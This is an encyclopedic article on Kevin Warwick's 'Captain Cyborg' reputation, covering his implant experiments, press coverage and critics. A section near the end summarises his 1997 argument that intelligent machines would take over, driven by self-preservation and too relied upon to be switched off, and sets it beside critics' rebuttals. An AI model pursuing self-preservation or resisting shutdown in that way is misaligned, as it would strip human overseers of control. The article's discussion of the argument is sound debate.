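# Kevin Warwick and his critics: the "Captain Cyborg" reputation

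## Who is Kevin Warwick, and why was he called "Captain Cyborg"?

Kevin Warwick, born in Coventry in 1954, is a British engineer who became professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in 1988. In August 1998 a doctor implanted a radio identification chip in his arm, and in 2002 surgeons implanted an array of electrodes in a nerve in the same arm. Warwick called himself the first cyborg, meaning a being with both living and artificial parts, and predicted that machines would come to dominate people. Newspapers and broadcasters covered him widely. From about 1999 The Register, a British technology news site that often mocked its subjects, began to question whether he deserved the attention. Its nickname for him, "Captain Cyborg", spread to other media, along with the complaints that he chased publicity and claimed more than his work showed. Some AI researchers made similar complaints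 under their own names.

### From telephone exchanges to cybernetics

Warwick left school at 16 and spent six years in the telephone service, now British Telecom, three as an apprentice and three as a technician. He learned A-level physics from a library textbook in his coffee breaks, as he recalled in *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), an oral-history interview for Archives of IT. He then took a first-class degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Aston University and a doctorate at Imperial College London, and worked at Newcastle, Oxford and, briefly, Warwick University. When Reading hired him in 1988 as professor and head of department, cybernetics there had about seven academics and too few students. He had to make the course more interesting and bring in research money, so attention was useful to him professionally well before the implants. He moved to Coventry University in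 2014 as deputy vice-chancellor for research, and is now an emeritus professor.

Prospect's *Rise of the Machines* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener popularised the word "cybernetics" in a 1948 book, taking it from a Greek verb for steering. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Warwick trained in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system behaving as wanted by measuring and correcting it. For his undergraduate project he built a "three-term" controller, a standard device in the field. This controller measures the gap between the value someone wants (a room at 20 degrees, say) and the actual value. It then adds together three corrections, which are proportional to the present gap, the gap accumulated over time, and the speed at which the gap is changing. His doctoral work was on self-tuning controllers, which estimate how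 a system responds while it is running and adjust their own settings accordingly. Most of his early papers are in this field and were not the source of the controversy about him.

### How the coverage began

When The Register took an interest in Warwick, he was already talking about a second implant, which would connect to the nerves of his arm so that a computer could move it with electrical impulses. A reporter phoned him four times and sent two emails. Four days later he still hadn't answered, though he had appeared in the Daily Mail, the Guardian and The Times in the previous week. The resulting article, *World's first cyborg*, is more doubtful than hostile. Its writer called Warwick's academic pedigree "impeccable" but could find no papers to support the more futuristic experiments, and promised to keep asking for evidence.

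The date of this article is uncertain. *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg*, The Register's 2001 look back at its coverage, dates the site's first doubts to November 1999, but the stored copy of the article is dated 6 July 2000. November 1999 is much more likely. The 2001 account quotes a phrase about a 2.5cm microchip as that month's news, and the same phrase opens the article. It also places the article before February 2000, when Wired magazine had Warwick on its cover. A list of earlier stories at the foot of The Register's *Captain Cyborg*, apparently arranged with the newest first, gives the same order. The July date may be an accident of filing. However, the 2001 account is not reliable on every point. Its writer remembered first hearing of the second chip in August 2000, but the first article is about that chip and appeared earlier on either date.

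The Wired cover prompted The Register to follow its one sceptical article with a campaign against Warwick. Wired had let Warwick write the cover story himself, and in *Cyborg 1.0* he described the 1998 implant and his plan to become one with his computer. By then, according to The Register, academics in cybernetics and other fields had been contacting it, delighted by the first article and offering evidence against him. The site replied to Wired with "Home truths: Bionic man takes the Metal Mickey", a pun on the name of a television robot and "taking the mickey", a British expression for making fun of someone. The article listed experiments that The Register considered failures, accused Warwick of embellishing what his experiments meant, and included criticism from fellow academics.

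The Register also reported moves to drop Warwick from a list of competent spokespeople kept by the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which promotes science to the public. Many of his peers reportedly felt he was damaging the serious study of AI. These claims should be attributed to The Register, because its 2001 summary of the report named no official, cited no document and did not say whether the attempt to drop him succeeded.

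The nickname first appears in the third headline in the site's own list, "Oh no! Here comes Captain Cyborg again", which places it in 2000, before October. The joke took little invention because Warwick was already presenting himself as a cyborg.

### A running joke with a method

The Register then covered Warwick's media appearances for some fourteen years, until the Turing test announcement of June 2014. Its *Captain Cyborg issues chilling TV warning* (2004) reported his appearance on Jeremy Clarkson's BBC series about inventions. By the time of *Captain Cyborg plans to milk you, human scum* (2008), readers were sending in sightings of him, in that case from Scientific American, and the writer pretended that the office had been holding crisis meetings over how quiet he had gone. The Register's report on the 2014 announcement, *Ukrainian teen created in lab passes Turing Test*, is mostly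 an ordinary news story, with the rules of the contest and a note that the university had not yet answered requests for details. Still, it introduced Warwick as a "media limpet" and attributed his statement to "Captain Cyborg".

Much of the scorn fell on other journalists. *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (The Register, 2001) told ZDNet and BBC News Online that they should know better than to quote Warwick on robot emotions and armed robot guards. It said the BBC's online team had promised to stop using him as a "walking-talking quote machine", then broke that promise after some of its best people left. This is only The Register's account. The site did approve when Sue Nelson of BBC Radio 4 pressed Warwick, pointing out on air that his supposed chip was still a set of six-inch circuit boards. In the same piece, the site offered to revise everything bad it had written if Warwick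 would explain how the system was meant to work, and asked to come and watch the experiment.

Some of the stories examined his studies as well as his quotations. When Warwick made news with the finding that a bacon sandwich could prepare a child for a day's study, The Register (2001) reported that the study had split 50 children aged eight to eleven among five breakfasts, ten to each, and given them three reasoning tests in a month. Readers could therefore see how small the study was. The site was less careful when it counted his publications. Warwick claimed more than 300 papers, a figure Times Higher Education also printed, but The Register said its own search had found fewer than 50. It did not name the index it had used, so nobody can repeat the count, and its writer had called the list of papers "as long as your arm" in the first article.

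The abuse grew over the years. The Register's *Captain Cyborg crops up in Focus magazine* calls him Kevin "Wally" Warwick (a wally is a fool) and jokes that he would be "sectionable", fit for compulsory psychiatric detention, if he honestly believed one of his own remarks. It also describes the 1998 implant as a reed switch, a simple magnetic contact, worn for a week. Warwick had actually carried a radio identification chip for about nine days. The error is small, and perhaps a deliberate belittlement, but a site accusing someone else of inaccuracy should have avoided it.

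### The case of Mark Bishop

In October 2000 The Register published "Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts", a story about a public talk by Mark Bishop, a lecturer in Warwick's own department. The story presented the talk, "Dancing with Pixies: strong artificial intelligence and pan-psychism", as the first public sign from inside the department of the academic anger against Warwick. The evidence for this was thin. The reporter had a notice of the talk in a local newspaper and the two men's academic CVs, and set Bishop's specialism in machine consciousness beside a passage in which Warwick's CV dwelt on research contracts worth over £2 million. The story does not quote Bishop and shows no sign that anyone asked him for a quotation.

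Bishop gave his own account twenty years later, and it supports the story more than that evidence would suggest. Warwick used to say that a group of small learning robots in his laboratory, the "Seven Dwarves", were "as conscious as a slug" because their neural networks had about as many artificial neurons as a slug has real ones. He thought only human bias kept people from accepting this. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, wrote that he had always found such remarks "a little bizarre" and eventually devised the Dancing with Pixies argument to show that they were absurd.

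Bishop uses a *reductio*, deriving an unacceptable conclusion from the opponent's claim that running the right program is enough to produce conscious experience. A program run on a known input goes through a fixed sequence of states. A digital counter, like the mileage display in a car, can go through the same sequence if a table matches each reading, in order, to a state of the program. Bishop argues that, given a suitable table, any open physical system could replace the counter over a finite period. So if the run produces experience, every such system does too, and consciousness is everywhere. Bishop finds this implausible, and so rejects the idea that computation produces consciousness at all.

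The Register was right that there was a disagreement inside the department and that Warwick's claims had helped provoke Bishop's argument. But it could not know from a talk listing whether Bishop meant any hostility, and his later account shows none beyond the word "bizarre". Warwick was not the only target either. The argument starts from work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and, if it succeeds, defeats every theory on which the right program would be conscious. It has critics, including the philosopher David Chalmers, so a talk about it could hardly prove Warwick wrong. The headline presented a dispute in the philosophy of mind as a personal attack, a mistake The Register might have avoided by phoning Bishop.

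### Kevin Warwick Watch and the wider press

Like The Register, a website called Kevin Warwick Watch made fun of Warwick. It dates from February 2000 and collected his press appearances. London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* called the site "hilarious, if slightly unkind" and noted that it kept running counts, including one of mentions of Mrs Warwick. The site had disappeared by 2014, when Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* described it as a catalogue of the times gullible reporters had repeated his claims.

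Dave Green, co-editor of the technology newsletter NTK, said that the site's main target was the uncritical press. In *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, an article for BBC News, Green (2002) made the related point that news stories, unlike scientific papers, do not set out a hypothesis, method and results, so readers who know Warwick's work only from the news have no good way to judge it. Green was a fairer critic than most. He allowed that Warwick's book *I, Cyborg* made "a brave attempt" to answer his detractors and documented his academic output at great length, but he thought it spoiled the effect by returning at the end to the enslavement of humanity.

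The nickname spread faster than the detailed objections. Techdirt's *Captain Cyborg Makes It To Newsweek* (2002) complained that Newsweek had mentioned Warwick's critics only in passing, without asking why he had them. The Guardian's Bad Science column used the name in a headline in April 2004, and the Telegraph did so in 2014. In 2019 an interviewer for Archives of IT mentioned the name to Warwick as something he had "earned", and Warwick murmured but did not object.

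### What Warwick made of it

Warwick thought his bad press began with an interview request he neglected. In an undated University of Reading profile, he said the 1998 implant had drawn far more reporters than he expected, so he had to choose whom to speak to. The Register, which he had never heard of, was "way down the list", and he never got back to it. "That seemed to trigger a certain amount of negative coverage," he said. The Register's first article confirms the unanswered calls, but they came more than a year after the first implant, and a snub does not explain why academics wrote in afterwards. In 2001 Warwick had told the Guardian, less generously, that putting himself out on a limb probably made a few people jealous. The Register replied by restating its whole case against him.

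According to Techdirt, Warwick told Newsweek that he enjoyed publicity and that it helped him get funding. Talk of a "publicity machine", which he associated with a group at Sussex University, amused him. He told Archives of IT that the machine was his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had photocopied some notes about the 1998 implant and sent them to newspapers. The story makes the operation sound homely, but it also confirms that the laboratory sought coverage.

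Warwick mostly took the mockery well. He told the University of Reading that The Register's articles were "generally light hearted", though sometimes close to offensive, and that they had given him some standing among people who spent much of their time online. Organisers of hackers' conferences invited him to speak "as this renegade sort of guy", which he found "quite nice in a way". He was far more bothered by the Guardian's Bad Science columnist, who wrote that Warwick might as well have carried the second implant in his front pocket. Warwick considered this factually wrong and tried unsuccessfully to reach the journalist and have it corrected.

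His other worry was Wikipedia. He denied running any campaign over what people wrote about him, but he kept an eye on his entry because students relied on the site for research. The Register had already used the word "wally", and he said that if his entry described him as one, "then students will think you are a wally".

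## Were the implant experiments research or publicity stunts?

Most of the mockery stemmed from two operations on Warwick's left arm, in 1998 and 2002. The operations were so different that a fair objection to the first may not apply to the second at all.

### The 1998 chip

The first implant grew out of a system in Warwick's department that let a computer recognise people at doorways by the smartcards they carried. His group was studying their habits, such as when each person went for coffee. Warwick told Archives of IT that around 1996 or 1997 the group started arguing about putting the identifying device inside somebody. They had some small glass capsules from Texas Instruments, designed to go inside computers so that someone with a scanner could tell the machines apart. Warwick took the idea to his GP, George Boulos. Sterilising the capsule was harder than they expected. Swain (1998)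 reported in *The latest in silicon implants* that it exploded in boiling water and that acid did not work, so they heated it in an oven and Warwick took antibiotics.

Boulos put the capsule into Warwick's upper arm on 24 August 1998. It was 22mm long and held a microchip and a tiny antenna but no battery. Warwick's *Upgrading Humans via Implants* (2008) explains that the antenna picked up power when it passed close to a larger coil carrying an electric current, and the chip used that power to transmit a fixed number by radio. The department's computer received the number, identified which doorway Warwick had reached, and opened the door to his laboratory, switched on the lights or, at the main entrance, greeted him by name. The chip took no measurements of his body and had no connection to his nerves. The team had chosen the arm so that he could wave it about if the signal was weak. Boulos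 removed the capsule after nine days.

In December 2000 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (SSAISB), a British society of AI researchers, attacked this experiment as part of a wider complaint about Warwick speaking for AI. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), written for the society's committee, pointed out that unless Warwick intended to walk around naked, a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* had made much the same point ten days after the operation, using the example of a smart card in the pocket of Warwick's tweed jacket. Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist, told the paper that the experiment was just an extension of wearable computing. The London Review of Books wrote in 2002 that the trick was really useful only to someone with severe physical disabilities,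 whose wheelchair could carry the chip.

The critics were right about what the chip did, since the department's own smartcards did the same job. But a smartcard could not test whether a signal would get out of an arm. In Wired, Warwick gave the aim as finding out whether information could pass to and from an implant, and it could. This was a real but small result, from one arm over nine days. He later made the more practical argument that nobody can forget, lose or steal an implanted chip. By 2008 he could point to nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam that admitted people by implant, and to American approval in 2004 of chips carrying medical information. The idea had some use, but the 1998 trial was still more a demonstration than an experiment.

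Colton's other charge, which he called more serious, was that the "experiment" had trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. He did not explain how. He may have meant that using an implant to open doors made medical implants look like toys, but he offered no evidence that anyone had come to think less of them. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about Warwick calling himself a cyborg.

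### Was he the first cyborg?

Green took "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", to mean a person with a mechanical or electronic device that aids or controls some bodily process. By that definition, people with artificial limbs or pacemakers were cyborgs long before Warwick, and so were deaf people with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve. According to Green, Warwick replied that these devices were only meant to fix a defect, whereas he was giving the body new abilities.

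The reply does not justify the 1998 claim. The chip aided no bodily process, so it fails Green's definition. On Warwick's definition, the new ability was making a door open by walking up to it, which anyone in the department with a smartcard could do. The claim is stronger for the 2002 implant, which briefly gave him a sense of distance that people do not naturally have. Even so, he was probably not the first. Swain's article of December 1998 also described a disabled patient at Emory University in Atlanta whose doctors had put electrodes in the brain to let the patient control a computer cursor by thinking about moving. Warwick himself wrote in 2008 that moving a cursor with neural signals alone is an ability "no normal human possesses", so by his own reasoning the patient met his definition more than three years before he did.

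MIT students who wore computers in the 1980s had already called themselves cyborgs, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Warwick claimed the title of first cyborg for the chip in 1998, yet in March 2002 CNN, in *cyborg in oxford*, reported that his second operation "effectively" made him the world's first cyborg. The narrower claim that he was the first person with an implanted radio identification chip is more plausible, although Scientific American, in *Self-Experimenters*, called him only "one of the first".

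### The 2002 implant

The second implant was much more serious work. Warwick wanted signals to travel both ways between his nerves and a computer, and he chose the Utah Array, a small square with 100 electrode-tipped spikes that he compared to a hairbrush. Researchers had tried the array in animals, but its suppliers had not cleared it for people. Warwick told Archives of IT in 2019 that to get some arrays he had to sign "a little note" saying his team would not use them in human studies. He said he was talking at the same time to Peter Teddy, a neurosurgeon in Oxford, about trying one in a person.

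By his own account, then, he gave an undertaking while discussing how to break it. This is a worse mark against the project than any of the jokes about badges, but none of his critics in 2002 made much of it. Green did joke about "surreptitiously obtained" electrodes. A BBC crew filmed the operation, so it was hardly secret, but it is unclear whether the people who approved it knew about the note.

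Surgeons implanted the array at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford on 14 March 2002, in an operation of about two hours. It measured 4mm by 4mm, with electrodes 1.5mm long, and they fired it with air pressure into the median nerve near Warwick's wrist, which contains both motor neurons, which carry commands to muscles, and sensory neurons, which carry feeling back. The surgeons ran wires from the array up the inside of his arm and out through the skin about 16cm higher, to a terminal pad. The team had wanted to implant the electronics too, but could only shrink them to the size of a cigarette packet, and one surgeon refused to put in anything bigger than a lighter. Warwick wore them in a gauntlet instead. The array stayed in for 96 days.

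Warwick, Gasson and colleagues published the main results in the peer-reviewed journal Archives of Neurology as *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (2003). The only subject was Warwick, the paper's first author and a healthy volunteer. In the central test he controlled a robot hand fitted with force and slip sensors. When the hand gripped something, a computer sent pulses of current into his nerve, and the pulses came faster as the grip tightened. Blindfolded, he used this feedback to apply a suitable force to an object. He later controlled the hand in Reading from Columbia University in New York, with signals crossing the internet in both directions.

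He also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. The chair's controller stepped through the possible actions in turn, and his nerve signal only had to stop it at the one he wanted.

Warwick and colleagues found no infection and no perceivable loss of feeling or movement in his hand. They removed the array because of mechanical fatigue in the connection through the skin. Warwick's response to stimulation improved considerably during the trial, which they took as a sign that he had learned to process the signals. This was a respectable pilot study, but it could not show how other people would respond, because its only subject had designed the project and badly wanted it to work.

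In the ultrasonic test described in Warwick's 2008 paper, the team fixed ultrasonic sensors to the rim of a baseball cap and converted their readings into pulses to the nerve. There were no pulses when nothing was nearby. As an object approached, the pulse rate rose linearly until the object was 30cm away, then stayed at its maximum. Warwick needed several weeks to recognise injected current reliably, but after that only five or six minutes to use the new sense. He could then walk blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual, and an object moved quickly towards him gave him a fright. He wrote that the new sense felt like neither touch nor movement. *"I, cyborg" Kevin Warwick*, a review of one of his lectures, described incoming signals as a tingling in the fingers.

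On 10 June 2002 Boulos pushed two electrodes into a nerve in the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena, and the team linked the couple through a computer. When she closed her hand three times, he felt three pulses. When he lifted a finger, she felt as if a bolt of lightning had run down her palm, Simon Collins reported in the New Zealand Herald. Her electrodes stayed in for only a day. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues described the method in *Thought communication and control* (2004), published in the engineering journal IEE Proceedings Communications. They called it a first step towards thought communication, which would need implants in the central nervous system. The link between the two nervous systems was real, but the message was a count of hand movements, which the couple could have sent by tapping each other on the arm.

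### Did it need surgery?

The lecture reviewer raised a version of the badge objection against the array, arguing that electrodes on the skin could have recorded the signals equally well. That may be true for opening and closing a robot hand, and Warwick and his colleagues reported no comparison. But their stated purpose was to assess the array itself, including how well a body tolerated it, which required implanting it. The reviewer also complained that Warwick had presented no tests for nerve damage and that his cybernetic experiments were not peer reviewed. The 2003 paper answered both complaints, at least for one hand, but it was not published until that October, nineteen months after the operation.

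Warwick publicised the implant before his team had tried to record any signals from it. *Don's Diary* (2002), which he wrote for Times Higher Education, describes a project that had cost well over £500,000 and had corporate sponsors to keep informed. Eight days after the surgery, he appeared on BBC breakfast television, the Today programme and CNN. The diary stops as the team connects the array to the computer for the first time, and Warwick tells readers that all will be revealed in his forthcoming book, *I, Cyborg*. He was withholding a scientific result to sell a book, or at least joking about doing so, and the book came out more than a year before the first journal paper.

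Experts also judged the project early. In New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002), Nick Donaldson of University College London said it would be good for the entertainment industry but would contribute nothing to neuroscience. He doubted that a team could do anything useful in a few weeks. His forecast was informed, and Warwick did not go on to report any notable discovery about how nerves work. But the 2003 paper was about whether a device could be useful, and such a study can be worthwhile engineering even if it contributes nothing to neuroscience.

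### What he promised and what he reported

Some of Warwick's aims for the second implant were realistic, but others went far beyond what an array in the arm was likely to do. The advertising for *I, Cyborg* prominently featured replayed movement. The blurb, as the bookseller QBD printed it, promised that a computer could store the patterns of pulses in his nerves and later play them back into the chip. Arthur (2002), reviewing the book in the Independent, quoted a passage suggesting that patterns sent into the nervous system could produce a sensation equivalent to drinking bourbon, rum or coffee. That was speculation about what an implant might do, so it is unfair to count it as a failed experiment.

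| Idea | What Warwick or his publisher said | What the experiments produced |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control | A stated aim, according to Green | Control of a robot hand, including from New York |
| Extra sense | An ultrasonic sense of distance, according to Green | Slow blindfolded walking with the sensor cap |
| Telepathy | "It is telepathy, but for real," he told Swain | Pulses that matched hand movements |
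| Emotions | Measuring their signals (Times Higher Education); transmitting them (Green) | No emotions among the results in either journal abstract |
| Replayed movements | Stored signals "played back" (QBD) | No replay among the results in either abstract |
| Drink | A sensation equivalent to bourbon, rum or coffee (Arthur) | Nothing resembling it; he felt pulses of current |

The Register had attacked the replay idea in October 2001, five months before the operation. It promised to "eat our hat" if sending an electrical signal to the arm achieved anything but a sharp reflex response. The bet was about making the arm move, which most of the published results do not address. Warwick's control of the robot hand does not count, because the signals were leaving his arm. The force feedback and the ultrasonic sense show that stimulation could give him graded information he could act on, which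 is much more than a reflex, but these were sensations rather than movements.

Warwick did intend to try for movement, and told New Scientist that it would be "fantastic" if his fingers moved. The only sign that they did is a line in Collins's report saying that Warwick let the robot manipulate his finger in return. It is unclear from this line whether the movement was controlled or a twitch, or even whether Collins had misunderstood the feedback pulses. The Register's prediction that his fingers would not move has therefore not been disproved. But it was wrong to predict that the final product would have none of the abilities Warwick listed for the chip. It quoted him listing remote control, extra sensory input, pain relief and new communication, and he achieved the first two and a very crude form of the last.

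### The reviewers and the front pocket

Green's review had the best scientific objection to the claims about emotion. He asked why Warwick believed that motor neurons in the arm handle moods. A nerve in the arm may carry some trace of stress, but that is very different from sending a feeling to another person. Green also thought Warwick had gone to New York because it made a better photo opportunity than controlling a robot across the office. The trip showed that the link worked over a long distance, but it added nothing to what was known about the nerve.

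Arthur was harsher. He rejected the drink idea because alcohol and coffee change brain chemistry, which stimulating nerves cannot mimic. He also compared Warwick's work with a 1995 American experiment in which a blind man with an electrode in his optic nerve reported seeing "a little light". This comparison is more damaging than the insults around it, since it means that producing a sensation by stimulating a human nerve was not new in 2002. Arthur also wrote that Warwick claimed to have already transmitted "emotions" over the internet, but did not quote him saying so. Green, writing twelve days earlier, had treated the transmission of emotions as a prediction that had not come true.

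Criticism from Ben Goldacre, the doctor who wrote the Guardian's Bad Science column, is harder to assess. The "front pocket" remark that so annoyed Warwick comes from Warwick's recollection in the University of Reading profile, and he may have been wrong about which implant Goldacre meant. The joke fits the 1998 chip, which would have opened the same doors from a pocket. If Goldacre meant the 2002 array, Warwick's complaint was justified, because an array in a pocket cannot record from a nerve or stimulate one.

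### The plan to chip a child

In August 2002 a man murdered two 10-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman, in Soham, Cambridgeshire. Within weeks a couple from Reading announced that Warwick would help them have a tracking chip implanted in their 11-year-old daughter. Wilson reported in the Guardian (*Girl to get tracker implant to ease parents' fears*, 2002) that the chip would signal over a mobile phone network to a computer, which would show her position on a map. Warwick accepted that the implant would not prevent abductions but argued that it would give parents a chance of finding a child alive. He wanted ministers to consider implants for all children.

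Children's charities objected to the implant. Tink Palmer of Barnardo's told Community Care, in *Tracking device implant criticised*, that she had "grave reservations". She worried about the psychological effect on the girl and warned that paedophiles might tap into the signals to find a child. The NSPCC pointed out to Wilson that abductions are extremely rare and that most abuse happens at home.

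The technical case was also weak. The 1998 chip had no battery and worked only near a coil, so it did not show that Warwick could build a tracker that worked across a country. He told Wilson he had yet to decide how to recharge the battery, and whether the device should transmit all day or lie dormant until an emergency. Yet he expected a doctor to fit it within months, and said he would not waste the parents' time if he thought it could not work.

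Warwick had been more careful in 1998, when a couple asked him about a chip for their autistic child, who often wandered off. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he dared not reply because the infringement on the child's liberty would be "enormous". By 2008 he was comparing tracking implants to vaccination. The family in Reading eventually withdrew because of the media attention, and the girl never had the implant. The proposal to implant her is the hardest of Warwick's implant proposals to defend, because he encouraged frightened parents to expect a device he had not finished designing.

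### What later implants owe to him

Later researchers used the same kind of array with much more success, mainly in patients. According to Scientific American, a team at Brown University reported in 2006 that a quadriplegic man had moved a cursor and a prosthetic arm through a brain implant. Warwick said in 2019 that five or six paralysed people had received the same implant as him. He was apparently the first person to have one, and his 96 days without infection were useful evidence. But the array came from Utah, and the Emory patient shows that work on brain implants for cursor control had begun before his operation.

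Work on amputees looks most like Warwick's. *Control of Prosthetic Hands via the Peripheral Nervous System*, a review of nerve-controlled prostheses, describes a 2008 trial in which a 26-year-old amputee controlled a prosthetic hand and received sensation from it through four thin-film electrodes, a different design from Warwick's. In *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, the researchers used Utah arrays, as Warwick had. They put one in each subject's median nerve and another in the ulnar nerve, and recorded from or stimulated through 96 electrodes on each array. Their subjects controlled several movements of a virtual hand and felt many sensations from the missing hand. This clearly resembles Warwick's 2002 experiment, though it does not prove that the researchers got the idea from him. Cady, Lambrecht and colleagues (2025), in *First-in-human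 implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication*, have since addressed the problem of wires through the skin, which ended Warwick's trial.

In 2002, Warwick's team named restoring movement after spinal injury as a hope. This has since been done with a method that is at most distantly related to the team's array in an arm nerve. In July 2026, researchers described a system that had returned hand movement and touch to a man paralysed from the chest down (The Next Web, *AI and a brain implant restored a paralysed man's movement and touch*, 2026). According to National Geographic, it stimulates both the brain and the spinal cord, and some of his sense of touch persisted when the devices were switched off.

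Warwick has a clearer claim in communication between people. When Christopher James of the University of Southampton announced an experiment in brain-to-brain signalling, he credited Warwick with having already shown that people could communicate through their nervous systems. Few researchers seem to have followed Warwick in enhancing healthy people, the part of the work he cared about most. In 2019 he knew of no further experiments of that kind, which surprised him, and he had not received the brain implant he had once hoped to have by 2015.

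## Why did AI researchers object to him speaking for their field, and how did he answer?

Warwick wanted to enhance healthy people because he expected machines to overtake people who weren't enhanced. He had made that prediction in *March of the Machines*, published in March 1997, well before his first implant. Many AI researchers thought the prediction was unfounded. They also disliked that the public was hearing about their subject from an engineer whose papers were mostly about control systems.

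### The takeover argument

Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, summarised the book for Times Higher Education the day after it appeared. Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, later got a shorter version out of him in an interview. Together they run as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans, even if they never think like humans or become conscious.
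3. People will give intelligent machines power over important things, including weapons, because in a war the side with the more intelligent system would win.
4. People will come to depend on the machines too much to switch them off.
5. Whatever is most intelligent, and has the power to act, will most likely be in charge. Humans will then be to machines roughly what animals are to humans.

Warwick answered the obvious objection, that somebody could switch the machines off, by asking readers to imagine trying to switch off the internet. He also gave Swain the example of the computers that run the stock market. He argued that switching off your own side's machines in a war could be deadly.

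Warwick's book gave self-preservation as the reason a clever machine would want to dominate people, according to *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of a slightly revised edition in the journal *Kybernetes*. People might build that goal into a machine, as they might with an autonomous weapon, or the machine might evolve it. Warwick was especially worried about stock-trading networks, because they pursue goals too fast for humans to check them.

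Andrew enjoyed the book but found large gaps in it. Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly true by definition that the most intelligent party will dominate. He also compared a machine to an unaided human brain. Andrew pointed out that rebel machines would face humans working with machines that had not rebelled, which made a takeover look "rather less likely". He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun", and was more worried that intelligent machines would hasten other disasters, through war or dependence on systems with undiscovered faults. His criticism is better than most that followed because it addresses Warwick's argument rather than Warwick himself.

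The strength of Warwick's claims varied from one publication to another. In Times Higher Education he told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. To Christopher he said only that more intelligent machines would "most likely" be in control. He was most cautious in The Independent, which quoted him as saying, "It's possible. It would be crazy to say it can't happen." Few AI researchers would have objected to that last claim, but he became famous for the stronger ones.

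His predicted dates also varied. Tech Monitor reported him telling the British Association's annual conference that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years. In the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (1997), the figure was ten. He made a much weaker claim in The Independent, predicting a computer that could match some human thinking abilities within 50 years. His proposal for an anti-proliferation treaty, also mentioned in the publisher's description, was more sober than the human farms.

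### Was he an AI researcher?

In 2000 Wired printed criticism of Warwick's expertise from Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex, Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh and Richard Reeve. Reeve had counted 20 papers by Warwick from a four-year period, of which 14 were about engineering, four were editorials and two were about AI.

Reeve's count supports the complaint that AI was a sideline for Warwick, at least in those years. It does not show whether the two AI papers were any good, and it depends on where Reeve drew the line between AI and engineering. Warwick replied by pointing to his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. In 1995, for instance, he and two colleagues published a paper on using a neural network to model and control a system. That paper could be counted as either engineering or AI, because it appeared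 in a control-theory journal but used an AI method.

The Register counted fewer than 50 papers, against a claimed 300. Its count may have included other people's work, because the site searched for any author called Kevin Warwick. The gap is large enough to justify asking him for a list, but an index can easily miss conference papers and older work. Even an accurate total would not have shown whether he knew much about AI.

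Warwick also replied that his research was teamwork. The Register had complained that he did not build the electronics for his second chip himself, and teamwork is a good answer to that, because a department head isn't expected to build everything himself. It is a weaker answer to the charge about his expertise, because a team can include AI specialists without its leader being the right person to speak for AI.

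Warwick did have some history in AI. He told Archives of IT that at Newcastle in the early 1980s he and a colleague, Costas Goutis, won a large European grant for intelligent robotics. Their robot had to find the right bolt or screw in a pot of mixed parts and pick it up. He also remembered being annoyed by the claim, in books of the period, that machines could never be creative. So he had not taken up AI just to sell a book, though this is his own account from more than thirty years later.

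His third reply was that his critics were jealous. An observer quoted by The Register in October 2001 similarly argued that AI researchers all had a vested interest in promoting their own line of inquiry, because their funding depended on their credibility. The Register retorted that people should instead be asking how a chip in the arm could give Warwick the hearing of a bat. His ultrasonic cap later partly answered that question, though it did not change his hearing. The Register was right not to accept jealousy as a reply, because Reeve's count would be just as accurate even if Reeve were jealous, and Warwick was competing for funding too.

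The most quoted insult came from Blay Whitby, another Sussex researcher. He said in February 2000 that for centuries people had strapped feathered wings to their arms and jumped off towers, and that the results "were not seen as serious progress" in flight. He wanted the public to pay more attention to serious scientists than to "tower jumpers". Warwick's only implant at the time was the one that opened doors, so the comparison was harsh but reasonable. It fits the 2002 array less well, because that operation led to a peer-reviewed paper, and it hardly applies to the takeover argument, which involved no self-experiment.

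Bundy and Harvey knew far more than most people about how to build AI systems, but that did not make them experts on what such systems would do to society in fifty years. Nobody had a good record of forecasting that. The researchers could fairly say that Warwick was not a leading figure in AI, but they needed arguments like Andrew's to show that his prediction was wrong.

In May 2002 the University of Sussex (2002) advertised a lecture by Warwick called "When will Cyborgs rule the World?" It named Whitby and Harvey as his critics and said it expected "some lively debate". The notice's headline called Warwick the "World's first cyborg".

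### The Christmas Lectures of 2000

The dispute became public when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures, a series for young people that Michael Faraday started in 1825. Times Higher Education reported that some scientists responded by calling him a "buffoon". Warwick suggested that it was arrogant to argue that humans would always be more intelligent than machines.

That did not answer the SSAISB, which had not argued this. In the society's article of 21 December, Colton complained about both Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who said that computers would never be intelligent, and Warwick, who said that robots would soon be intelligent enough to take over. He called them both "computologers", because they used computer science to predict the future much as astrologers use astronomy. He wrote that everyone was entitled to their beliefs, but that AI researchers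 had been wrong to leave these largely unchallenged.

The word is funny but unfair to both men. Astrologers have no plausible account of how planets could affect anyone's career, whereas Penrose and Warwick gave reasons that other people could examine. They disagreed about whether machines could become more intelligent than humans, but Warwick told Christopher that Penrose agreed humans would have problems if machines did.

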